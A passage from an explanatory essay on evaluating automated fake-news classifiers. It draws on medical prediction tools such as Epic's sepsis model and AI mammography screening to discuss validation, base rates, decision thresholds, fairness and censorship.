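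Giving a system the summaries comes close to giving it the answers, but a system that can use them is still useful. The same false claims circulate repeatedly, so a system that reliably matches new posts to existing fact-checks would save fact-checkers a lot of repeated work. It would help much less with a story that nobody has checked yet.

### The Epic sepsis model

In one well-documented medical case, a program that estimated patients' risk of sepsis looked good to its developer but disappointed its users. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic records software to hospitals, released the program in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

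In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction program on about 38,500 admissions at their own hospital. External validation means testing a model on data from somewhere other than where it was developed. They measured the program's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis would get a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. At the threshold they examined, the program missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

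University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic and the research team defined sepsis differently. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The codes were a convenient proxy label, as healthcare costs had been for the extra-care software.

A single external test was also not enough to establish how accurate the first Epic sepsis model was. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external validations of the model produced AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A hospital that read only the most favorable study would have missed the poor results elsewhere.

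Another weakness of the first model was that it used antibiotic prescriptions as an input. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics may already suspect an infection, and to that extent the model gave doctors no new information. Facebook's classifier had a similar weakness. It used comments expressing disbelief, and a score based on those will rise after readers have already noticed a problem.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which fixed the antibiotics problem and could be tuned to each hospital's own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. It outperformed the first version at all four, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. This time, Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 were reasonably accurate.

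The researchers also checked whether the program warned of sepsis before doctors suspected it. They recorded when staff first ordered antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a blood test for lactate, and treated the earliest order as the moment somebody suspected sepsis. When they measured the program against that moment, its AUROC dropped only slightly. When the program was right, its median warning came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours earlier, depending on the site. A platform could make the same comparison by recording whether its classifier flagged a post before the first fact-check or user report, since even an accurate classifier adds little if it usually flags posts later.

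But the same program performed differently from place to place. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold score of 14 out of 100, whereas Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more sepsis cases. The program performed worse at the specialist centres, which treat more complicated cases. A platform that sets one threshold using American posts and applies it in forty countries takes a similar risk, usually with less local data for detecting the mistake.

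The headline figures also exclude some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded anyone who developed sepsis within that hour without one. At Michigan this removed 30.1% of the sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases. News classifiers that depend on comments or sharing patterns also lack data when a story first appears, and a test that includes only posts with plenty of comments will not measure how well they work at that stage.

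### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a hospital runs a model on current patients and records its output without showing it to anyone treating them. This avoids a problem with testing any system already in use, where acting on a prediction can change whether the prediction appears correct.

Wong and colleagues faced this difficulty because their definition of sepsis required that staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to do both, and the patient could then count as a correctly predicted case of sepsis. Patients whom nobody treated could not count as cases. The researchers say they would ideally have run both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts. The team instead ran only the old version silently, and checked that the rate of sepsis diagnoses had not changed after the new one took over.

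This is probably the easiest clinical design for a platform to copy. The company could score every post for a month without acting on the scores, then give professional fact-checkers a sample that includes low-scoring posts. The fact-checkers should not see the scores, since a high one might bias them towards "false". They should also be able to answer "can't tell" and revisit those posts a year later. At the price Aslett and colleagues paid, a sample of 10,000 would cost about $500,000, which is not much for a company the size of Meta.

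The objection that false posts would circulate freely during the trial matters most if the platform has no other protection. A platform that already uses a classifier can keep it working and run the replacement silently beside it. This test is less clean because the old system still influences which posts spread and attract attention, but it is much better than switching systems based on a benchmark.

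An outside researcher could not run such a trial alone. The Michigan team could test Epic's program because their hospital used it and held the patients' records. A social network company holds the posts, the scores and the record of what it did about them, and no customer both uses the program and holds the records needed to test it, as the hospital did.

### Randomised trials and simulated cases

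A silent trial can show whether a system's judgements are accurate, but not whether using the system does any good. Medical researchers prefer to test that with randomised trials, and a leading example for AI is the MASAI trial in Sweden. Researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women attending breast screening to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in much of Europe. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones.

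Viktoria Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group. The AI group had almost the same rate of false positives and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists. Detecting more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which appear between screenings and include those the screening missed. In *The Lancet* in 2026, Jessie Gommers and colleagues reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The difference may be due to chance, but the researchers could conclude that the AI-supported method was no worse.

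Platforms are well equipped to run experiments of this kind because they routinely show different versions of a product to different users. But readers talk to each other. If a platform demotes the hospital story for half the townspeople, the other half will still see it and tell them, and the measured effect will shrink. Randomising by whole town or region would reduce the problem, but the experiment would need many more towns or regions.

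The platform could also randomise which flagged posts it demotes. Suppose the classifier flags 1,000 articles and the platform leaves a randomly chosen 100 alone. A year later, fact-checkers examine all 1,000 again. If a much larger share of the untouched articles have turned out to be true, demotion may have suppressed evidence that would have vindicated the others. Accuracy testing would not reveal this effect. The articles that the classifier passed also deserve a later check, which would be the closest equivalent in news to counting interval cancers, those diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one due.

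Deciding what to measure would be harder than running the experiment. A cancer is a fairly definite outcome, while a platform would have to choose between measuring what people believe, share or do. In *Online COVID-19 Misinformation and Infodemic Governance During the Peak Pandemic Period*, Liu and Yue (2026) reviewed 100 studies from 2020 to 2022 and found the evidence much better developed for detecting and describing misinformation than for evaluating responses to it. Medicine is not always ahead in this respect, as the large study of Epic's second model was not designed to find out whether it saved lives.

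Simulated cases are cheaper and put nobody at risk. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), it reached the right diagnosis in 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80% and 47%. This format tests a diagnostician better than a set of labelled images does, because the system has to decide what to find out next. Still, each simulated case has a known answer, and the diagnoses had no consequences for real patients.

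A developer could build the same kind of test from news stories that have since been settled. The system would start with only the first report, and could then request the hospital's statement, the drug's recall history or an interview with a nurse, some of which would be unavailable. It could also decline to give a verdict. The stories would have to be more recent than the model's training data, or the model might reproduce outcomes it had learned in training.

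### Who bears the errors

An average accuracy figure can hide the fact that one group suffers most of the mistakes. The informational justice framework of Neumann and colleagues is a way of finding such groups. It builds on the four roles described earlier, and attaches to each a kind of justice that errors can violate. For the hospital story, it works out roughly as follows:

| Role | Kind of justice | Error that does the harm |
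|---|---|---|
| Source: the local website | Participatory: an equal opportunity to be heard | The system labels its true story fake |
| Subject: the hospital and its doctors | Recognitional: a fair and accurate portrayal | A false accusation passes as genuine |
| Seekers: the townspeople | Distributive: a fair share of good information | Either of the above |
| Source of evidence: the nurse | Epistemic: being believed as much as her knowledge deserves | The system ignores or discounts her account |

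An auditor should choose which error rates to compare according to the unfairness suspected, because a system can pass one comparison and fail another. To check whether some publishers are silenced unfairly, the auditor should compare false positive rates between groups of publishers. To check whether false stories about immigrants are missed more often than false stories about other people, the auditor should compare false negative rates, grouped by whom the stories are about.

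Errors can also accumulate from one step to the next. A system first picks out claims worth checking, then looks for evidence, then reaches a verdict. Suppose each step succeeds for 90% of the false claims aimed at one community and 70% of those aimed at another, and that the failures are independent. The system will then catch 73% of the false claims aimed at the first community and only 34% of those aimed at the second, so a gap of 20 percentage points at each step becomes a gap of 39 points overall.

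Neumann and colleagues expect some of the worst gaps at the first step, choosing which claims are worth checking, where few people look for them. If claims must interest the general public to qualify, a rumour that circulates only among recent immigrants may never be checked, however much it harms them. The evidence is also unevenly distributed. They calculate that North America has about 136 fact-checking organisations per billion people and Asia about 19. A test set of already-checked claims won't reveal either problem, because it leaves out the neglected claims.

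The framework is conceptual, and the paper does not test any actual system. It gives reasons to expect certain injustices and ways to measure them, but no evidence that any platform commits them. Using the framework also requires knowing who belongs to which group. Group membership is easy enough to identify for a broadcaster like Univision, which serves Latino audiences, but an auditor who guesses individual users' gender or ethnicity may cause harm.

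### Unequal sanctions under neutral rules

The best-known complaint about unequal treatment comes from American conservatives, who have long accused social media companies of punishing them more than liberals. They do seem to be punished more. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (2024), Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues examined 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 presidential election. Pro-Trump users were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended as pro-Biden users, according to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*.

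The pro-Trump users had also shared far more links to untrustworthy news sites. This difference remained when the researchers used ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people, and even from panels made up only of Republicans, so it does not depend on ratings from liberal fact-checkers. They found similar patterns in other data, covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

A neutral rule can have unequal results when one group shares more false posts than another. In a hypothetical case, two groups each share 1,000 posts, of which 200 are false in the first group and 100 in the second. A classifier catches 80% of false posts and wrongly flags 5% of true ones, whoever shares them. It will flag 160 false and 40 true posts from the first group, 200 in all, and 80 false and 45 true posts from the second, 125 in all. A program that sanctions every flagged post will therefore sanction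 the first group 1.6 times as often as the second.

So a difference in sanctions is not enough to establish bias. Oxford Internet Institute's *social media users actions rather than biased policies could drive differences* concludes only that the difference in sharing *could* explain the difference in enforcement. Twitter might also have been unfair. To rule that out, researchers would need to know why it suspended each account, including those suspended for spam or harassment, and whether it treated users who behaved alike the same way.

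Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, used X's Community Notes instead of professional raters. Under that system, a post counts as misleading only if a politically diverse set of users agrees. Posts by Republicans were flagged 2.3 times as often as posts by Democrats, although Republicans were not meaningfully over-represented among X's users. This makes it harder to attribute the difference to fact-checkers' politics, though the volunteers still choose which posts to write notes about.

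Neither study measures a classifier's mistakes, but the result for The Root concerns them. The magazine already had a reliable rating, so a higher rate of misinformation in its articles is unlikely to explain why the model flagged 73% of them. To get the same kind of evidence about political bias, an auditor would need to take posts that fact-checkers from both sides accept as true and count how many from each side the system flags. If one side simply has more posts flagged overall, the system could be fair, unfair, or even too lenient towards that side.

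Evening up the totals could make things worse. Neumann and colleagues describe reports that Facebook, after complaints of bias, changed its standards so that it no longer labelled some conservative content it would previously have flagged. That may have satisfied the publishers, but it left conservatives, the most likely readers of the unlabelled stories, with less protection from misinformation than other users.

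## Setting the threshold and weighing the two kinds of error

A platform that wants to mislabel fewer genuine articles can raise its threshold, but it will then miss more of the fake ones. The right threshold depends on how common fake articles are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Suppose a platform runs a classifier on 100,000 articles, 1% of them fake, and the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are both 95%. It flags 950 of the 1,000 fake articles and 4,950 of the 99,000 genuine ones, so only about 16% of its flags are correct. A program that never flagged anything would classify 99% of the articles correctly, compared with 95% for this classifier.

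### How common fake news is

The 1% base rate is realistic if fake news is measured as a share of the time people spend on news. Allen, Howland and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem*, used panels that recorded what Americans watched on television and looked at on computers and phones from 2016 to 2018. Fake news took up 1% of their time on news and 0.15% of their time on media of any kind. At a base rate of 0.15%, fewer than 3% of the classifier's flags would be right.

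Neither percentage is quite what a platform needs, because both measure minutes instead of articles and rely on outlet labels. The researchers counted almost anything on a list of 98 websites as fake, and the list included hyperpartisan sites such as Breitbart. The totals also include television, where Americans got more than five times as much news as online and the researchers counted no station as fake. Excluding television, fake news made up about 7% of the time people spent on news, by a rough calculation from their figures.

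Newer estimates vary even more. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* reports that about 0.47% of some 16.6 million tweets with links in September 2021 pointed to websites that NewsGuard rated unreliable. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) reports much higher rates on some platforms. It covers posts from October 2025 in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Fact-checkers judged samples that favoured widely viewed posts on six platforms, and found misinformation in 25% of the TikTok posts, 15% of the Facebook posts and 1% of the LinkedIn posts. The figures are high partly because the researchers searched only for five subjects prone to misinformation, such as health and migration, and left irrelevant posts out of the calculation.

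The table applies the same hypothetical classifier to 100,000 items at each base rate.

| What the base rate measures | Base rate | Fake items flagged | Genuine items flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time Americans spent on all media | 0.15% | 143 | 4,993 | 3% |
| Tweets with links | 0.47% | 447 | 4,977 | 8% |
| Time Americans spent on news, including television | 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
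| Time Americans spent on online news | about 7% | 6,650 | 4,650 | 59% |
| TikTok posts on high-risk subjects in four EU countries | 25% | 23,750 | 3,750 | 86% |

A platform can make its flags more reliable by using the same classifier only on subjects where misinformation is common. Screening programmes do something similar when they invite only the age groups in which a disease is fairly common.

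### The same odds in breast screening

Breast screening has a base rate close to the one in the example. According to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026), screening in England found 19,291 cancers in 2024–25, or 9.0 for every 1,000 women.

In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists working without AI recalled 38.3 women per 1,000 for further tests and found cancer in 5.7. With AI, they recalled 37.4 and found cancer in 6.7. Between 15% and 18% of the recalled women therefore had cancer, about the same as the share of correct flags in the news example.

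A classifier can therefore be acceptable even if most of its flags are wrong. Screening programmes accept about five unnecessary recalls for each cancer because a missed cancer can kill, while a recall leads at first only to more tests. Doctors want better odds before they do anything more invasive. In the German study, 59% of the women who had a biopsy without AI support had cancer, compared with 65% of those who had one with it.

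A platform could likewise use a low threshold for sending an article to fact-checkers and a much higher one for demoting it. Aslett and colleagues paid five fact-checkers a total of $50 per article. At that rate, reviewing all 5,900 flagged articles would cost about $295,000, or $310 for each fake one found, and reviewing all 100,000 would cost $5 million.

Even for the same disease, programmes set different thresholds. An early analysis of Sweden's MASAI trial, summarised in *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists recalled only about 2% of women, and that 25% to 28% of those recalled had cancer. The Swedish trial covered a wider age range than the German study, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the German radiologists seem to have been more willing to recall a woman on weak evidence.

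### From costs to a threshold

Let *q* be the probability that an article is fake. Let C_FP be the cost of flagging a genuine article and C_FN the cost of passing a fake one, each compared with making the right decision. If the platform flags the article, the expected cost is (1 − *q*) × C_FP, because the flag does harm only if the article is genuine. If the platform passes it, the expected cost is *q* × C_FN. Flagging is the better choice when

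*q* × C_FN > (1 − *q*) × C_FP

which rearranges to

*q* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the threshold, *p*. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, *p* is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, *p* is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80%. Only the ratio matters, so nobody has to measure how bad either error is on its own. This helps doctors too, because they usually cannot measure the gains and losses from a medical decision, as *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* points out.

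Doctors can also start from a threshold and work out how they are weighing the two kinds of error. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. This doctor is using a threshold of 10%, and so is treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

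The same reasoning applies to a change of threshold. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* tested an AI system on the mammograms of women whom radiologists had already recalled. One threshold would have spared about 600 women an unnecessary recall but missed about 17 more cancers, or one for roughly every 35 unnecessary recalls avoided. Anyone who thinks a missed cancer is worse than 35 unnecessary recalls should reject that threshold.

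The rule works only if *q* is a real probability, and a classifier's score often isn't. The hospital article's score of 0.83 may not mean that it has an 83% chance of being fake. Suppose half the articles in the training data were fake, but only 1% of those on the platform are. In the training data, a score of 0.83 meant odds of about 4.9 to 1 that an article was fake. On the platform, genuine articles outnumber fake ones by 99 to 1, so the odds become 4.9 to 99, and the probability that the hospital article is fake is about 5%. This assumes that the fake articles on the platform otherwise resemble those in the training data, and that the genuine ones do too.

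A platform that used the uncorrected score would demote the article at a threshold of 80%, while one that corrected the score would leave the article alone even at a threshold of 10%. The platform could not detect this mistake from the AUROC, which measures only whether fake articles tend to score higher than genuine ones. Vickers and colleagues make the same point about patients. Dividing everyone's predicted risk by ten would leave the AUROC unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would be told that it was 4%.

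### Whether the classifier is worth using

The threshold rule applies to one article at a time. To judge a classifier's effect on all of them, researchers in clinical decision analysis use a measure called net benefit:

net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

TP is the number of fake articles flagged (true positives), FP the number of genuine articles flagged (false positives), and *n* the total number of articles. The last term, *p*/(1 − *p*), equals C_FP ÷ C_FN and converts false alarms into the number of missed fake articles that would do the same harm. A platform that flags nothing has a net benefit of zero. By the standard in *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a classifier is worth using only if it does better than both treating nobody and treating everybody.

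In the example, TP/*n* is 0.0095 and FP/*n* is 0.0495. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, *p* is 10% and

net benefit = 0.0095 − 0.0495 × 1/9 = +0.004

The classifier is worth using. It does as much good as a fact-checker who caught 400 of the 1,000 fake articles and flagged nothing else. Flagging every article would have a net benefit of −0.10.

If a false alarm costs four times as much as a miss, *p* is 80% and

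net benefit = 0.0095 − 0.0495 × 4 = −0.19

The platform would now do better to switch the classifier off. The 4,950 false alarms would do as much harm as missing 19,800 fake articles, while switching it off would miss only the 1,000 that exist.

The classifier breaks even when a miss is about 5.2 times as bad as a false alarm, so it does more harm than good if the two mistakes are equally bad. At a base rate of 0.15%, a miss would have to be about 35 times as bad for the classifier to break even. At 25%, the classifier would be worth using even if a false alarm were six times as bad as a miss.

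When false alarms are very harmful, a developer can raise the threshold instead of switching the classifier off. Suppose that, at a higher threshold, it catches only 30% of fake articles but wrongly flags just 0.05% of genuine ones. It then flags 300 fake articles and about 50 genuine ones. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the net benefit is about +0.001, so the classifier is useful again. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the net benefit is about +0.003, lower than at the original threshold. Which threshold is better depends on how bad each kind of error is, so a developer who reports that one is "optimal" has made an assumption about this.

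### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that this risk makes value judgements an unavoidable part of science. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner argued that people should demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

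Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decision to whoever has to act on them. For news, the developer would supply a well-calibrated score and the platform would choose the threshold. This division of labour is sensible, but choosing the threshold still requires a value judgement.

It also leaves out the judgements that go into the score. Heather Douglas showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists face the same problem much earlier, for example when they decide whether an ambiguous slide of a rat's liver shows a tumour. The data scientists whom Domínguez Hernández and colleagues described made such a decision when they counted "half true" as misinformation, before their classifier produced any scores.

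A default setting can have the same effect. For *Child and Adolescent Mental Health Misinformation on TikTok* (2026), Testart Aguirre, Ilies and Hudon trained a small model to find misinformation among 122 videos, using features such as their length, subject and number of likes. The model flagged any video that scored above 0.50. This seemingly neutral threshold treated a miss as nearly five times as bad as a false alarm because of how the model was trained. Only 21 of the videos contained misinformation, and the researchers followed a common practice of giving the rarer group more weight so that both groups counted equally. Each video with misinformation therefore counted almost five times as much as each of the others, and a score of 0.50 corresponded to a real probability of roughly 17%.

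The model caught about 14 of the 21 videos it should have flagged and wrongly flagged about 29 others. Using the default threshold does no harm in an exploratory study. If a platform used it, the company would be accepting a trade-off between missed videos and wrong flags that nobody had discussed.

Douglas later argued that it is legitimate to use values to decide how much evidence is enough, but not as a reason to believe something. By this standard, a platform may ask for stronger evidence before it demotes the hospital story, because the townspeople could be in danger if the story is true. It must not treat the hospital's anger as evidence that the story is false.

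### Who should set the costs

In medicine, patients can often influence the threshold. Vickers and colleagues describe a father of young children, particularly afraid of cancer, who might want a biopsy even at a fairly low risk, and an older man who dislikes invasive procedures and might reasonably wait. Both can be right, since each is weighing the consequences for himself. A platform usually sets one threshold for everybody, and its losses from an error differ from society's. A missed fake story may lose the company an advertiser but do a reader much more harm.

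One alternative is to ask the public. For *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* (2023), Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues gave 2,564 Americans 16 hypothetical cases each. In each, an account had posted misinformation about an election, vaccines, the Holocaust or climate change. The researchers randomly varied details such as who had posted it, how many followers the account had and what happened as a result. Respondents chose whether to remove the posts and whether to penalise the account.

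Respondents chose to remove the posts in 58% of cases about climate change, 66% about vaccines, 69% about the election and 71% about the Holocaust. Compared with no consequences, severe ones such as deaths made them 9 percentage points more likely to remove the posts and 19 points more likely to suspend the account. If the account had done the same thing before, they were 4 points more likely to remove the posts and 17 points more likely to suspend it. Whether the posts were completely false or only misleading made little difference.

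These answers support making the threshold depend on the likely harm. They are less helpful for deciding whose view of the harm from each error should count. On every subject, most Democrats wanted to remove the posts, while Republicans split almost evenly on three subjects and mostly preferred to leave up posts denying climate change. Republicans were also more likely to believe some of the false claims, but even among people with accurate beliefs, the parties differed on removal. When asked to choose between protecting free expression and preventing disinformation, 47% of all respondents chose free expression.

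A more serious limitation is that respondents knew every post in the survey was false or misleading, whereas a platform has to decide what to do about an article that is probably, or only possibly, fake. The survey therefore contains almost no information about C_FP. Someone who would remove a false post about vaccines might still refuse to let a platform demote five true articles to catch one false one.

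Researchers could ask people how many genuine articles they would let a platform demote to stop one fake one, much as Vickers and colleagues' doctor was asked about biopsies. They should ask separately about health, politics and celebrity gossip. The answers would not settle the matter, since a majority may care too little about a small publisher's right to be heard. Kozyreva and colleagues also say that public preferences should not be the only benchmark. But a platform could publish the ratio it uses, rather than leave it hidden in a setting, so that people can object to it.

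Platforms could also let readers choose their own thresholds, at least for warnings on their own feeds. This would come closest to the prostate example. It would work less well for the hospital story, because a reader's choice of a strict filter also affects other people. It reduces the website's audience, and the reader may later tell neighbours that there is nothing wrong with the drug.

### Costs that fall on different people

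The man deciding about a biopsy can compare the two mistakes because he would suffer from either. Mistakes about the hospital story harm the website, the doctors and the townspeople, and each group would give a different ratio if asked. Kozyreva and colleagues call the values in such cases "incommensurate", meaning they have no common unit.

Medical screening shares part of this difficulty, because a programme also sets one threshold for many people, and some women have an unnecessary biopsy so that the programme can find other women's cancers. But each woman risks both a missed cancer and a false alarm when she accepts the invitation, whereas a publisher mainly risks a false alarm.

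Net benefit also treats 100 false alarms as 100 times as bad as one. That is reasonable for unnecessary biopsies on 100 different men, but in news the harm depends on how the false alarms are distributed among outlets. A hundred could close a small website but might do little damage if spread across 100 national newspapers. Reporters at other outlets may also start to avoid the subject, and a count of flagged articles would not include the stories they decided not to write.

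The harm from a miss is also uncertain, and may often be small. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that ran for several months around the 2020 American presidential election. It reduced what participants saw from untrustworthy sources by about 70%, with no measurable effect on the attitudes and beliefs the researchers examined, even among people who had previously seen a lot of this material. This makes it hard to defend a nine-to-one ratio for ordinary political misinformation by arguing that each miss changes minds. The experiment is weaker evidence about rarer and more serious harms, such as a patient abandoning an effective treatment.

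Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated the harm done by Facebook posts about COVID-19 vaccines by combining how persuasive each post was with how many people saw it. According to MIT Sloan (2024), misleading posts that fact-checkers had not flagged were less persuasive than flagged misinformation, but far more people saw them. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* puts their overall effect at 46 times that of the flagged posts. The unflagged posts included factual reports of healthy young people who died after being vaccinated.

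So falsity is a rather poor proxy for harm. Even a classifier that detected false posts perfectly would not have prevented most of this effect. To reduce the rest, a platform would also have to demote accurate reports, which a low threshold for fake news does not justify.

### Weighting detection by harm

Most developers still train classifiers as if every fake article mattered equally. Aïmeur and colleagues warn that such a detector can catch many political fakes while consistently missing medical ones, which are rarer but can do more damage to the people who rely on them. Because medical fakes are rarer, missing them would barely lower the detector's overall score.

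Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *RAEGNet*, tried to correct this by training a classifier to predict both whether an article was fake and how harmful it would be. Five annotators supplied the harm labels, giving each article one of five levels according to how much damage it could do if it were false and spread widely. Celebrity gossip was typical of the lowest level, while the top two included stories about health, disasters and public order. The annotators agreed closely.

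On three datasets, the full model caught between 95% and 97% of the high-harm fake articles. Without the part that learned about harm, it caught between 90% and 92%, so including that part cut misses by about half or more. The share of flagged articles that were fake hardly changed. But in the largest dataset, fake articles were about as common as genuine ones, so these results do not show how many false alarms the model would raise on a platform where 1% of articles are fake.

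The harm scores also estimate only the harm of missing a fake article, not the harm of flagging a genuine one, and the two often rise together. The annotators would presumably have rated the hospital story as highly harmful if false, because it could frighten patients away from treatment. But if it is true, suppressing it could leave patients taking a contaminated drug. The threshold depends on the ratio of the two harms, so if both are ten times as great as they are for a piece of celebrity gossip, the threshold is the same.

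By contrast, a low threshold makes sense for a false claim that lemon juice cures cancer, because missing it could lead to a death, while wrongly demoting a genuine article about lemon juice would do little harm. To tell these cases apart, Shen and colleagues would also need to ask their annotators how much harm it would do to suppress the article if it were true.

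## Removing, demoting or warning, and the charge of censorship

The harm from a wrong flag depends on what the platform does next. If it wrongly adds a note to the story about the contaminated drug, the website loses some credibility, but if it deletes the post, nobody in the town can read it there. The Oversight Board's April 2023 opinion, *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation*, describes what a flag on Facebook or Instagram could lead to during the pandemic. The board is a panel of outside experts that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions.

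The table lists the main actions open to a platform, roughly from the most severe to the least.

| Action | What the speaker loses | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending the account | Future posts as well as past ones, true or false | Everything else the account would have published |
| Deleting the post | The post, and often some standing with the platform | Any chance to read it there |
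| Cutting advertising income | Money to pay for reporting | Possibly later articles |
| Demoting the post | An unknown part of the audience | The post, unless they look for it, and usually any sign that something has changed |
| Covering it with a warning screen | Readers who don't click through | A little time |
| Adding a label and a link | Some credibility | Nothing, if the label is accurate |

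Platforms often combine these measures. Under Meta's pandemic rules, a post that a fact-checker rated "false" got a warning screen, a link to the fact-check and a lower place in the feed, and the account that posted it received a strike. After enough strikes, Meta stopped recommending the account, cut off its advertising income and told visitors that it had shared misinformation. A website could lose this income even if all its posts stayed online.

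Some of the softer measures also limit a post's audience more than their names suggest. Over 90 days in late 2022, only 10% of Facebook users who saw a warning screen uncovered the post behind it. Demotion has a less predictable effect, because it lowers a post's ranking score and the result depends on the other posts competing for a place in each reader's feed. Posts from popular accounts and busy groups start with high scores and may lose little of their audience, so demotion probably does the most harm to small publishers such as local websites.

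When Meta demotes a post before fact-checkers review it, they may never get to it. The company told the board that fact-checkers never reach the overwhelming majority of posts in the queue, and that most of those posts aren't false, though it gave no evidence for the second claim.

### Why automated labelling looks like censorship

Critics of moderation often borrow an argument from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill thought that anyone who silences an opinion assumes they are infallible, because the opinion may be true. It may also be partly true and supply something the accepted view lacks. Even if it is entirely false, people who never hear the truth challenged tend to forget the reasons for it.

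Mill accepted the objection that everyone has to act on fallible judgement, but he distinguished between relying on a belief because it has survived every attempt to refute it and assuming it is true in order to prevent the attempt. A platform may reasonably give weight to the hospital's denial while others are free to contest it, but if it hides the story because of the denial, it removes the means of finding out whether the denial was honest.

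The argument is weaker for pure fabrications, because Mill was mostly concerned with opinions on religion, morals and politics, and an invented death toll adds little to anyone's understanding. But a classifier's score doesn't distinguish fabrications from unpopular claims that may turn out to be right.

A second argument concerns prior restraint, which means stopping speech before publication, as states once did by licensing printers, instead of penalising it afterwards. Llansó (2020), in *No amount of “AI” in content moderation will solve filtering’s prior-restraint problem*, argues that better technology can't answer this objection, because even a perfectly accurate filter would inspect everybody's speech before anyone had complained and block some of it without a hearing.

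In *The digital prior restraints*, Vargas (2025) examines the same objection to upload filters, which scan material as users post it. Copyright holders and governments fighting terrorism have asked for these filters, while civil society groups and the UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression have opposed them. The European Court of Human Rights permits some prior restraints but examines them very closely, partly because, as it said in a 1991 case brought by the *Observer* and the *Guardian*, news is "a perishable commodity" and even a short delay can make it worthless.

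Most fake-news classifiers act after publication, so strictly speaking they fall outside the definition of censorship. *How Vulnerable Are Automatic Fake News Detection Methods to Adversarial Attacks?* (Koenders, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) summarises a European study in favour of removal after publication, except for obviously illegal material and nuisances such as spam. For breaking news, though, there can be little difference between acting before and after publication. If a classifier demotes the hospital story within seconds, mainly people who already know where to find the post will see it.

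Scale makes each mistake larger. A newspaper editor who wrongly rejects a story leaves its author free to try other papers. Rosen (2020) reports in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* that Facebook put warning labels on about 50 million posts in April 2020 based on about 7,500 fact-checks, or roughly 6,700 labels per fact-check, by using software to find copies of whatever the fact-checkers had rated. This method applies correct verdicts very efficiently, but it spreads wrong ones in the same way. *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* notes that people often justify automation by the size of the platforms, and questions whether effective automation would be desirable even if companies achieved it.

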